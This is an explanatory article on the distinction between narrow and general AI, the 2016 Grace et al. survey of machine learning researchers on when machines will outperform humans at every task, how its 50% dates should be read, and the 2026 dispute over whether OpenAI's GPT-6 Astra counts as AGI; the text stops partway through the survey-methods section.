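# Narrow and general AI, and surveys of when AI researchers expect machines to outperform humans at all tasks

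## What do narrow AI, general AI and a 50% date mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that do things people use their minds to do. Writers commonly divide AI systems into narrow and general. A narrow system is competent at one task or a limited family of tasks. A general system, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), can match people across most or all cognitive tasks. Engineers have built narrow systems for decades, but people still disagree about whether any current system counts as AGI.

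The best-known evidence on when general AI might arrive is a survey that 352 machine learning researchers answered in May and June 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) combined their answers and reported a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task within 45 years, and a 50% chance of every job being automated within about 120 years. To interpret these numbers, a reader has to know which event the researchers had in mind and what kind of claim "a 50% chance within 45 years" is.

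### One task or any task

Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is a clear case of narrow AI. Its programmers had built it to play chess, and an engineer had to move the pieces for it. The same program could not have filled in a tax return or explained to Kasparov where he had gone wrong.

A hypothetical general AI could work in a company's accounts office, move to the legal department and later train as a dispatcher, with no more preparation than a capable new employee would need. Nobody would rewrite its software between jobs, and its skill would carry over to work its makers never had in mind. A large enough collection of narrow programs might look much the same from outside, but the difference would show when someone gave it a job that none of its programs could do.

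The phrase "artificial general intelligence" goes back at least to 1997, when Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used it in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about future arms races. He meant systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that could replace a person in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". His examples included managing a mine and planning a battle.

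The phrase spread through a book on powerful, broadly capable AI, edited by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that in about 2002 they could not settle on a title, and "Real AI" seemed too controversial. Shane Legg, who had once worked for Goertzel, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence", and the book came out under that name in 2005. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only afterwards.

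At the time, the futurist Ray Kurzweil was using "strong AI" for nearly the same idea and "narrow AI" for its opposite. Goertzel disliked the pairing because the natural opposite of "strong" is "weak", which seemed an odd word for a machine that played chess as well as Deep Blue, and because philosophers already used "strong AI" for something else.

### Strong AI and superintelligence

That other meaning comes from the philosopher John Searle's 1980 paper *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. He used "weak AI" for the view that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind, because they let researchers state and test hypotheses about it more exactly. He used "strong AI" for the view that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind" and literally understands what it processes. Searle did not object to weak AI, but he tried to refute strong AI.

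Searle asks the reader to imagine a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with batches of Chinese writing and an English rulebook that tells him which symbols to hand back when he receives others. With practice, his answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he still understands none of the Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding, because the man does everything a computer does when it runs one. Some critics replied that the man is only one part of a larger system, and that the whole system understands. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rulebook and do all the work in his head, and still not understand Chinese.

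The outcome of that exchange has no bearing on what machines can do, because Searle assumes that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. He could be right and a machine could still learn every job in the economy. Gubrud made the same distinction in 1997. His general systems did not have to be "conscious", so long as they could replace human brains in the work. The 2016 survey was also about performance. A person who says that "strong AI" is impossible may mean that machines cannot have minds or that they cannot be versatile, and evidence on one of these claims settles little about the other.

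Superintelligence is further along the same scale than general AI. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* quotes the usual definition, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom: an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Bostrom's examples of such fields are social skills, wisdom and creativity in science. A system could be fully general and still fall well short of this.

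### How many tasks, how well, at what cost

"General" is a matter of degree. Goertzel himself calls the word problematic, because every real system will have limits and will solve some kinds of problem better than others. Anyone estimating when general AI will arrive therefore has to choose at least three cut-offs.

Definitions of general AI differ in the range of tasks they include, which may be most tasks, nearly all or every one, with or without physical work. They also differ in whether the machine has to match a typical person, match an expert or outperform everyone. A third difference is cost. A machine that drafts contracts as well as a good lawyer but uses ten thousand dollars of electricity per page has the ability in one sense, but it would be too expensive for law firms to use.

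Published definitions of narrow AI, general AI and a 50% date differ. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) surveyed experts about a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. *AGI*, by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, quotes OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. METR itself uses AGI to mean AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including months-long projects. It also notes definitions based on economic effects rather than ability, such as $100 billion in profits or 10% world economic growth.

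Grace and her co-authors chose their own term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which they say was meant to capture the widely discussed notions of "human-level AI" or "general AI", as opposed to "narrow AI". HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", a definition that is close to the strictest in every respect.

| Definition | Range of tasks | Standard | Cost |
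|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | Most human professions | At least as well as a typical human | No condition |
| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | Better than humans | No condition |
| METR | The vast majority of non-physical work | Expert | No condition |
| HLMI, from Grace and colleagues | Every task | Better than human workers | Cheaper than human workers |

The team started with Müller and Bostrom's wording and deliberately made it stricter. AI Impacts, the research group that ran the survey, says in its fuller account, *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), that this was partly because the team feared people had read the older definition as a fairly low bar.

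The new wording does not specify which human workers the machines must beat. Other questions in the survey did: a laundry-folding robot had to match the median clothing-store employee, while a running robot had to beat the fastest human runners. For HLMI, respondents could picture the average worker or the best one in each trade. If they pictured the best, HLMI comes close to superintelligence, and the two differ only in how far machines outperform humans. AI Impacts records that the survey asked separately about machines "vastly better than humans at all professions", and respondents estimated the chance of these appearing within two years and within thirty years of HLMI.

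The definition also uses the plural "machines", so it doesn't require a single system that can learn any job. A large collection of narrow systems, one for every task, would satisfy it as written, even though the term is meant to capture general AI. In practice the difference is probably small, because building a machine for an unfamiliar task is itself a task, so a collection that covers every task has to include machines that can extend it. But respondents who pictured one versatile system may have been predicting a rather different event from those who pictured a million specialized products.

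*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a later survey of a similar population, also uses the abbreviation "HLMI", but for "human-level" machine intelligence. It defines this as machines that can collectively perform almost all economically relevant tasks. "Almost all" is an easier target than "every", so the forecast date should be earlier.

### What machines could do and what people use them for

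The 2017 paper gives a shorter definition than the one respondents read. The full text, in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, includes two more instructions. Respondents were to ignore aspects of a task for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being acceptable as a jury member. Without this instruction, a law that reserves juries for people could delay HLMI forever, however capable machines became. The other instruction was "Think feasibility, not adoption." AI Impacts (2022) kept both when it repeated the survey.

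A task is feasible for machines when they could do it, and adoption happens when people actually hand it over. If a firm builds a system that handles telephone banking better and more cheaply than a bank's staff, the bank may still keep its staff for years because a regulator wants a person on the line or the new system will not connect to the old records. Wages and employment figures respond to adoption, which the survey team told respondents to leave out, so a 50% date for HLMI is not a forecast of mass unemployment in that year. Adoption can also happen before machines do a task as well as people. Companies install automated phone menus because they cost so little, even though most callers would prefer a person.

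The survey's milestones were 32 specific tasks, for which feasibility had a more exact definition. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement it in less than a year, whether or not any laboratory would choose to. A milestone could therefore become feasible before anyone had built the machine and without any public event, which makes these forecasts awkward to check. For HLMI, by contrast, respondents were asked about it "existing".

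A smaller group of respondents was asked about occupations instead of tasks. Their question was about the full automation of labor, the point when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. It included the same instruction about feasibility.

### Reading a 50% date

Most people who think seriously about when general AI will arrive have in mind something like a spread of chances over many years, not a single year. The standard way to write this down is a cumulative probability curve, which shows the chance that general AI will have arrived by each future year. If *T* is the unknown time of arrival, the curve is *F*(*t*) = P(*T* ≤ *t*). The curve can never fall, because if general AI has arrived by 2040, it has also arrived by 2050.

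Here are some points on an invented curve, for a forecaster thinking about some future machine:

| Years from now | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that it has happened by then | 4% | 10% | 32% | 50% | 72% | 90% |

Her 10% date is 10 years away, her 50% date is 30 years away and her 90% date is 80 years away. She thinks the machine is as likely as not to exist by the 50% date.

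She gives less than a 2% chance that the machine will arrive in year 30 itself, so her 50% date is not a prediction that it will arrive that year. The chance of arrival within any period is the difference between two points on the curve. From year 20 to year 30, it is 50% minus 32%, or 18%. From year 10 to year 20, it is 22%, so her 50% date falls outside her most likely decade. She gives a 32% chance that the machine comes within 20 years and a 28% chance that it takes more than 50, and neither outcome would show that she had reasoned badly. Forecasts like this can only be checked in large numbers. If a forecaster's 50% dates are sound, roughly half of the events should have happened by those dates.

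The 50% date also doesn't show how spread out a forecast is. Another forecaster might share her 50% date but put his 10% date at 27 years and his 90% date at 33. Their forecasts would otherwise differ greatly, and a government preparing for an early arrival would care a good deal about which one to believe.

The 50% date also moves as time passes. Suppose 20 years pass and the machine has not appeared. The forecaster has to drop the 32% she had placed on those years and rescale the remaining 68% to 100%. Half of 68% is 34%, so her new 50% date is where the old curve reached 66%, at about year 45. The date was 30 years away when she began and is now about 25 years away, though she has learned only that the machine has not appeared yet. Her 50% date can keep moving later in this way even if her view is otherwise steady.

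A questionnaire can collect points on such a curve in two ways. In a fixed-probabilities question, respondents estimate how long it will take for an event to reach a given probability. AI Impacts asked half of the relevant respondents how many years they expected before the probability of HLMI existing reached 10%, 50% and 90%. In a fixed-years question, respondents estimate the probability after a set number of years, which here were 10, 20 and 40. The invented forecaster would answer "10, 30 and 80 years" to the first question and "10%, 32% and about 60%" to the second. Both sets of answers describe the same belief, so in principle the choice of question should make no difference. Both versions told respondents to assume that human scientific activity would continue without major negative disruption. The resulting dates therefore leave out the chance of disruption by a war or a collapse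 of research funding, and a forecast that included it would presumably be somewhat later.

A 50% date depends on how the milestone is defined. If HLMI exists, then machines can also do most professions as well as a typical person, which is the milestone Müller and Bostrom asked about. That easier milestone is therefore at least as likely as HLMI by any given year, and its 50% date can't be later. Grace and colleagues make this point about earlier surveys, which often used less demanding definitions and so, other things being equal, should have produced earlier dates. A researcher could consistently answer 2040 to Müller and Bostrom's question and 2060 to the question about HLMI.

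## Are today's AI systems narrow or general?

When AI Impacts ran its survey in 2016, officials and researchers agreed that all existing AI was narrow and that general AI was a long way off. Some of them drew conclusions from this about which risks deserved attention.

*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a White House report published in October 2016 by the US National Science and Technology Council, accepted what it considered the expert consensus that general AI was at least decades away. It concluded that fears about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy, and that the best way to prepare for distant risks was to work on the security, privacy and safety problems AI was already causing. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, had compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In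 March 2017 Steven Mnuchin, the US Treasury secretary, said AI was 50 to 100 years away from taking people's jobs, so it was not on his radar.

Even if general AI is far off, Mnuchin's conclusion doesn't follow, because a firm can replace its telephone staff with a system that only answers telephones. The council had a better argument, since existing problems are easier to study than imagined ones. But that argument works only if the most dangerous abilities arrive late, together with generality. A machine that was very good at one dangerous thing and mediocre at most others would undermine it.

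Meanwhile, a few companies had made general AI their stated goal. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, traces the revival of the term AGI to the 2010s, when companies such as OpenAI began using it as shorthand for machines that would rival and then surpass human intelligence. The institute says the term later became part of their marketing.

### One system, many tasks

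Deep Blue could only play chess. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in September 2026, can draft a tax return from a wage statement and lay out a circuit board, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In one demonstration, the model formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while it searched for food and booked a tennis court.

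Astra is plainly not a narrow system. It is built on a large language model, a program that learns to predict text from an enormous collection of examples. Its makers then train the model further to follow instructions, and users give it a task by describing what they want. OpenAI did give Astra extra training for professional work, so some of its breadth is deliberate, but nobody wrote separate programs for contracts and tennis courts.

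Language models also fail at tasks that ordinary people can do. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions, so players have to experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs it, reports that people can solve every game. But its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of only 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7, two leading models from earlier in 2026. OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also did badly. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), staff recall being puzzled by this because Sol had already solved long-standing open problems in mathematics.

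People in the industry call this pattern "jagged". R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, predicting that AGI would arrive within a couple of years and still be jagged. It also quotes Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, on models that solve complex mathematics and struggle with "some very dumb problems". A person who can prove a new theorem can usually work out a simple game, so a reader who hears that a machine has done the first will naturally assume it can do the second.

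Today's AI systems fall between the two definitions. They do far more than a limited family of tasks, but nobody has shown that they match people on most tasks.

### Degrees of generality

One response is to replace the two categories with a scale. Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed the best-known one in *Levels of AGI* in November 2023. As the AGI Society notes in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), it rates how broad a system's abilities are separately from how well it performs. A system is either narrow or general, and in either case its performance can be "emerging" (about as good as an unskilled person), "competent" (at least as good as the median skilled adult), "expert" (the 90th percentile), "virtuoso" (the 99th) or "superhuman". Morris and colleagues classed Deep Blue as a virtuoso narrow system and the ChatGPT of 2023 as emerging AGI. The distinction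 is useful because people often treat "general" as a synonym for "powerful". But someone still has to decide how many tasks a system must handle to count as general, and a single level poorly describes a system that is a virtuoso at mathematics but below emerging at simple games.

*A Definition of AGI*, published in October 2025 by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and many co-authors, accounts for uneven abilities by measuring each one separately. It defines AGI as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that underlies many IQ tests. Each ability is worth 10 points: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, vision, hearing and speed.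 GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored about 57%.

The scores for individual abilities are more informative than the total. Both models scored zero on storing new long-term memories, while GPT-5 did very well on mathematics and on reading and writing. Weighting the abilities equally is a convention, and it can mislead. A system that scored 90% would look almost general by this measure, but it would perform poorly as an employee if it forgot everything it had learned at the end of each day.

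The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates "general-purpose AI models", which it defines as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition makes no comparison with human ability, so a model can be general-purpose under the Act without being AGI. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a rough indicator that a model is general-purpose is that it was trained with more than 10²³ computing operations and can generate language, images or video. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", which brings further duties.

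### How much work can they do?

Most definitions of general AI are based on how much of the world's work a system can do, which cognitive tests don't measure. Two research groups have tried to measure this directly and got very different results.

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT FutureTech (2026) tested language models on tasks from people's jobs. They started from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalog of the tasks that make up each occupation. They kept tasks that involved text and for which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of a worker's time, and ended up with 6,648. They wrote up to two concrete examples of each task, and five models from a pool of 41 attempted each example. People with relevant job experience then rated the results from 1 to 9, imagining how a manager would react. A 7 meant that the manager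 could use the work without edits.

Across more than 60,000 ratings, the models reached this minimum 60% of the time. They matched an average worker in 49.7% of ratings and did better in 27%. Results varied by type of job, but less than talk of jaggedness might suggest. The success rate at the minimum standard ranged from 49.8% for legal work to 69.0% for the text-based part of installation, maintenance and repair.

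The length of a task made surprisingly little difference. Mertens and colleagues fitted a curve in which the odds of success depend on the logarithm of the time a person would need:

log-odds of success = *α* − 0.27 × log₁₀(time)

Each tenfold increase in task length therefore multiplies the odds of success by *e*^(−0.27), or about 0.76. If a model succeeds 60% of the time on tasks of one length, it succeeds roughly 53% of the time on tasks ten times as long. Newer models also improved on short and long tasks by about the same amount, which the researchers liken to a rising tide. On tasks of about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from 60% to 70% between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025. The researchers found little sign of new models jumping ahead on some groups of tasks while standing still on others, as one would expect if ability were a collection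 of separate skills. This is decent evidence that the underlying ability is broad.

The 60% success rate is weaker evidence about work as a whole. The researchers left out purely physical tasks and chose the rest because a language model looked likely to help with them, so the rate covers the part of the economy where these systems should do best.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on 240 entire projects, most of them from freelancers on the platform Upwork, in fields such as game development, architecture, product design and data analysis. Each project included the client's brief, the input files and the product that the professional had delivered. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Evaluators compared each AI system's attempt with the professional's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it as the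 commissioned work. In October 2025 the best system succeeded on 2.5% of projects, or about six.

Both groups included a standard close to that of an ordinary worker, but one reported success about half the time and the other almost never. Accumulating errors may explain part of the difference. If a system gets each part of a 20-part project right 80% of the time, independently, and any failed part ruins the project, the whole project succeeds about 1% of the time. But this can't be the main explanation, because in the MIT data long tasks failed only slightly more often than short ones. The kind of work probably matters more. The MIT tasks fit into a written prompt and a written answer, while an architect's client wants drawings that agree with each other and open in the right software. A system can therefore be good at a large share of the tasks in a job description without being able to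 do the job.

The 2.5% score on the Remote Labor Index also dates from 2025, before GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7, Sol and Astra. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional tasks on which Sol had scored 18.1%. The tests differ, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but the 2025 result is a poor guide to what the best systems can do now.

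### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 2026, to a limited group of customers at first. Axios reports that Brockman said at the press briefing that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He finished with "Welcome to the AGI era." Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced without qualification that AGI had arrived, and said that OpenAI had trained Astra on 100,000 Nvidia chips, according to *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026). Some researchers who answered a poll in October 2026 also said that AGI already exists.

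The AGI Society points out that neither executive gave a definition. Huang had made the claim once before, in March 2026, on Lex Fridman's podcast. According to R&D World, his standard then was an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, and he said there was zero chance of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia. By that standard, a system could be AGI without being able to run an established firm.

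In *Reacción a "OpenAI's new Astra model"*, Ramón López de Mántaras, a veteran Spanish AI researcher, dismissed the statements from OpenAI's executives as marketing aimed at investors. Both companies stand to gain a great deal from the claim, but it could still be true, and Astra's results were strong enough to deserve an answer on their merits.

The most striking result was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that earlier models had failed at. OpenAI's announcement gives Astra's score as 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%. Both are correct, but they come from different harnesses, the software that passes the state of the game to the model and sends the model's moves back. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's model, and during a game the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness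 uses features that OpenAI built for Astra, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations so that the model can keep using its earlier work.

The harnesses differ mostly in memory, which greatly affects the scores. In the Standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning OpenAI's settings allowed. In the Provider Adapter harness, it never scored below 96.7%, even with reasoning effort set to "none". The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* also found a mistake in the comparison that spread most widely after the launch. It put Astra's 99.9% next to Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's did not.

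The Next Web's headline is exaggerated, though. With both models in the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, still an eightfold improvement in one generation. OpenAI had reported in July that keeping the reasoning and compressing the conversation tripled its scores on the benchmark, but that gain would not have brought Sol close to 99.9%. Astra needed the better memory to get a near-perfect score, but most of the progress came from the model.

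The fair score depends on the question being asked. People playing these games remember their earlier reasoning, so it seems odd to deny a machine the same memory. People who use Astra at work will also have the memory features switched on. ARC Prize replies that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions, where it must decide for itself what to write down. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

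ARC Prize had expected machines to keep needing more trial and error than people even after they could solve the games. But in the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize still said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". It had already warned when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI. Its reasons are that the games have fixed rules and definite endings, while the world outside them is more complex and open-ended.

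Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry's claims, objected on similar grounds. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he called the model impressive and probably a genuine advance. He was pleased that it built explicit symbolic models of the games, an approach he had long advocated. But he said nobody outside OpenAI knew how robust this ability was. He expected Astra to do best on tasks where a computer can check the answer and to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

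Marcus also has his own test, based on a bet he made with the policy researcher Miles Brundage at the end of 2024. The bet covers ten tasks, ranging from writing short biographies without invented facts to writing Pulitzer-worthy books and making Nobel-worthy discoveries. They regard success on at least eight as strong evidence of generality. By September 6, Marcus thought Astra might manage one or two, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*.

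In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the consultancy Forrester accuses Marcus of unfairly raising his standard for AGI. It notes that he helped develop the definition published by Hendrycks's group, which requires the abilities of a well-educated adult, and then turned to a list that includes feats closer to superintelligence. The criticism is reasonable, because almost no well-educated adult could win a Pulitzer. But Forrester's own standard is too low, because its lowest stage of AGI only has to work effectively in one domain under close supervision, which is close to what most people mean by narrow AI.

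Definitions of general AI differ on the range of tasks, the standard of performance and the cost.

Brockman and Huang's case is strongest on range, because Astra does mathematics, programming, design and office work, and can learn an unfamiliar game. But these are all computer tasks, not physical work, and OpenAI has not shown the model doing a job for months. Its performance also varies widely between tests. Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 41.4% on AutomationBench and 40.9% on OpenAI's internal data science tasks. The strongest part of Marcus's objection, which doesn't depend on Pulitzer Prizes, is that reliability matters too, because an accountant who gets nine tax returns right and invents figures in the tenth is not competent.

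Neither side has said much about cost. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed, so $18,817 would have paid for more than a thousand human attempts. Prices may well fall quickly, and a puzzle game is not a typical piece of work. But HLMI requires machines to be cheaper than people, and nobody has offered evidence that today's systems meet that requirement.

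| Yardstick | What it asks for | Astra in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Forrester, lowest stage | Effective work in one domain under close supervision | Met, in Forrester's judgment |
| ARC Prize | Learning any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human | ARC Prize does not claim it |
| Marcus and Brundage | Eight of ten demanding tasks | One or two, by Marcus's estimate |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | Not shown |
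| HLMI | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | Not met |

The charter is the most awkward entry for OpenAI because the company wrote it. OpenAI also has a test that is fairly close to it, GDPval, which covers economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations. The launch materials did not include a GDPval score, according to *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, a post on the technology blog Tech Trenches. A high score would not have settled the matter, because GDPval tests single tasks rather than whole jobs, but it would have been more relevant than a result on a puzzle game. According to the same post, the label now has fewer consequences. Until April 2026, OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft were due to end once OpenAI was judged to have reached AGI, but a new contract removed that condition.

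People have had this argument before. When a 2023 paper claimed that GPT-4 had "a form of general intelligence", Marcus objected in Communications of the ACM that outsiders could not test the claim without knowing what was in the training data. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 did unexpectedly well on the first version of ARC-AGI. François Chollet, who created the test, called o3 a milestone on the way to AGI but said it still failed at a fair number of simple tasks (Fortune, 2024). In both cases the critics were right that the evidence fell short of the claim, but this did not mean that progress had stalled, since the systems had also become much better.

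### Where the distinction still helps

The distinction between narrow and general AI remains useful at the ends of the scale. "Narrow" correctly describes Deep Blue and many systems now in use, such as programs that read X-rays or flag suspicious card payments. The distinction also helps people avoid the common mistake of assuming that a machine that does one difficult thing can also do easier ones. The AGI Society gives a recent example. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to a famous open problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. An unreleased model had produced the proof, and Astra had only helped to verify it. A company's best results may come from several systems, and they don't show that it has one system that can do everything.

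The distinction between narrow and general AI is a poor guide to danger, which is what officials in 2016 wanted from it. OpenAI classed Astra as its first model to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that it might be able to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Researchers were still arguing over whether the model was general, so a government that waited for them to agree before taking the risk seriously would have acted too late.

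Because of this distinction, forecasters have to say which event they mean. If Brockman is right by some reasonable definition of AGI, then AGI arrived within about ten years of the 2016 survey. But HLMI, the event whose timing the survey respondents predicted, would still not have arrived.

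## Whom did the 2017 survey ask, and how were the answers combined?

Five researchers ran the 2016 survey. Katja Grace and John Salvatier were at AI Impacts, Allan Dafoe and Baobao Zhang were political scientists at Yale, and Owain Evans was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Grace and Dafoe also held posts. That institute, the Future of Life Institute and the Open Philanthropy Project supported the work, and all three took a strong interest in the dangers of advanced AI. The team used a simple rule to choose whom to invite, rather than picking people who shared its concerns.

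### Who got an invitation

Grace and colleagues invited people who had published in 2015 at NIPS (now called NeurIPS) or ICML. These are two of the leading conferences in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. Of the 1,634 people they contacted, 352 (21%) responded.

The rule kept the team's own preferences out of the sample, but it also determined who counted as an expert. A doctoral student with one co-authored paper at these conferences could be invited, but a roboticist who had never published at them could not. The median respondent had worked in the field for six years, and about 92% of respondents were men. They came from 43 countries, and about 30% had taken their first degree in Asia, 27% in Europe and 25% in North America. 82% worked in academia and 21% in industry, so a few must have worked in both.

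Grace and colleagues compared respondents with people who had ignored the invitation and found the respondents somewhat more junior and less cited. This comparison counted 406 respondents instead of 352, perhaps because it included people who started the survey but answered little of it.

The survey was confidential and took about 12 minutes. The invitation email offered a financial reward but did not mention the survey's content or goals, because the team worried that researchers with strong views would be the most eager to reply. An email about machines replacing humans would probably have attracted both enthusiasts and worriers. Researchers could still quit once they saw the questions, but they decided whether to open the survey without knowing its topic.

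Each person got a random selection of the questions, including four of the 32 milestones, which kept the survey short but left some questions with few answers. Only 24 people estimated when AI would beat the best players of the video game StarCraft 2, and 52 estimated when it would work out the physical laws of a virtual world. If half of those 24 people got each question format, the StarCraft date comes from about a dozen answers of each kind. The questions about HLMI and full automation of labor also went to only some of the respondents, so each of those headline dates comes from fewer than 352 people.

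### One survey, three dates

Respondents answered between May 3 and June 28, 2016, but the preprint did not appear until May 2017. Grace (2017) apologized for the delay a few weeks later in *Some survey results!*. The team had held the results back because academic publishers might not want findings that were no longer news. The Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research published the journal version, *Viewpoint* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018), in July 2018.

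People therefore cite the same survey as a 2016, 2017 or 2018 study, and a reader could mistake it for three surveys that agree. Respondents were counting from 2016, so "within 45 years" means by 2061. They answered about a year before Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, and their answers were two years old when the journal published them.

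### Two ways to ask for a date

Half of the people who got each question named years for fixed probabilities, and the other half named probabilities for fixed years. Earlier surveys about human-level AI had used fixed probabilities, while psychologists who study forecasting had used fixed years. People gave later dates in the fixed-years format, both in the survey and in the team's pilot studies. Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance on which format produces better forecasts, so they gave the two equal weight.

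AI Impacts reports that most of the fixed-years questions asked about 10, 20 and 50 years, but a typo changed the 50 to 40 in the question about HLMI. (The paper itself lists 10, 25 and 50 years.) The 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), kept the 40 so that its results would be comparable with the earlier ones. The typo has little effect on the headline dates, because the team could fit a curve to any three points. But it prevents a direct comparison of the answers about tasks and jobs 50 years ahead.

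The team also tried an indirect method borrowed from the economist Robin Hanson. Respondents said how long they had worked in their part of AI and how much of the distance to human-level ability that field had covered in that time. If someone had worked in computer vision for 10 years and thought it had covered 20% of the distance, the remaining 80% would take another 40 years at the same pace. The headline dates don't use these answers.

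### From three answers to a curve

Each respondent supplied three points, and the team needed a whole curve. Otherwise it could not have combined a person who had named years with a person who had named probabilities. For each respondent, it fitted a gamma curve, a standard statistical curve that starts at zero, never falls and gets ever closer to 100%:

*F*(*t*) = 1 / (Γ(*k*) *θ*^*k*) × ∫₀ᵗ *x*^(*k*−1) *e*^(−*x*/*θ*) d*x*

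*F*(*t*) is the probability that the event has happened within *t* years, and Γ(*k*) is a constant that makes the curve approach 100%. The curve has two adjustable numbers. The scale, *θ*, sets how widely the curve spreads over time, and the shape, *k*, determines whether the chance of the event is highest at the start or rises to a later peak.

The team chose *k* and *θ* for each person by least squares. If the person's three points are (*t*₁, *p*₁), (*t*₂, *p*₂) and (*t*₃, *p*₃), the best curve is the one that makes this sum as small as possible:

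(*p*₁ − *F*(*t*₁))² + (*p*₂ − *F*(*t*₂))² + (*p*₃ − *F*(*t*₃))²

For the forecaster whose 10%, 50% and 90% dates are 10, 30 and 80 years away, we can try a curve with *k* = 2 and a scale *θ* of 18 years. When *k* is 2, the formula simplifies to *F*(*t*) = 1 − (1 + *t*/*θ*)*e*^(−*t*/*θ*), which gives 11% at year 10, 50% at year 30 and 94% at year 80. The forecaster left a 10% chance that the event would take more than 80 years, but this curve leaves only 6%. A computer would adjust *k* and *θ* until it could not reduce the sum any further. The sum would never reach zero here, because a curve with two adjustable numbers usually can't pass through three given points.

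The gamma curve also assumes that the event will happen eventually, but *Forecasting AI Progress* points out that a respondent may think there is some chance HLMI will never exist. Respondents never saw the curves, so they could not object to them.

In the 2023 round, 196 of the 2,778 respondents gave probabilities that fell over time. Such answers are inconsistent, because a machine built by 2040 has also been built by 2050, so Grace and colleagues removed them. Other respondents wrote a calendar year such as 2033 when the question asked for a number of years. Small changes to the code and to this kind of data cleaning moved the 2022 round's 50% date from 2059 to 2060.

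### Averaging the curves

To combine *n* respondents, the team took the average of their probabilities at each future year:

average curve at year *t* = (*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)) / *n*

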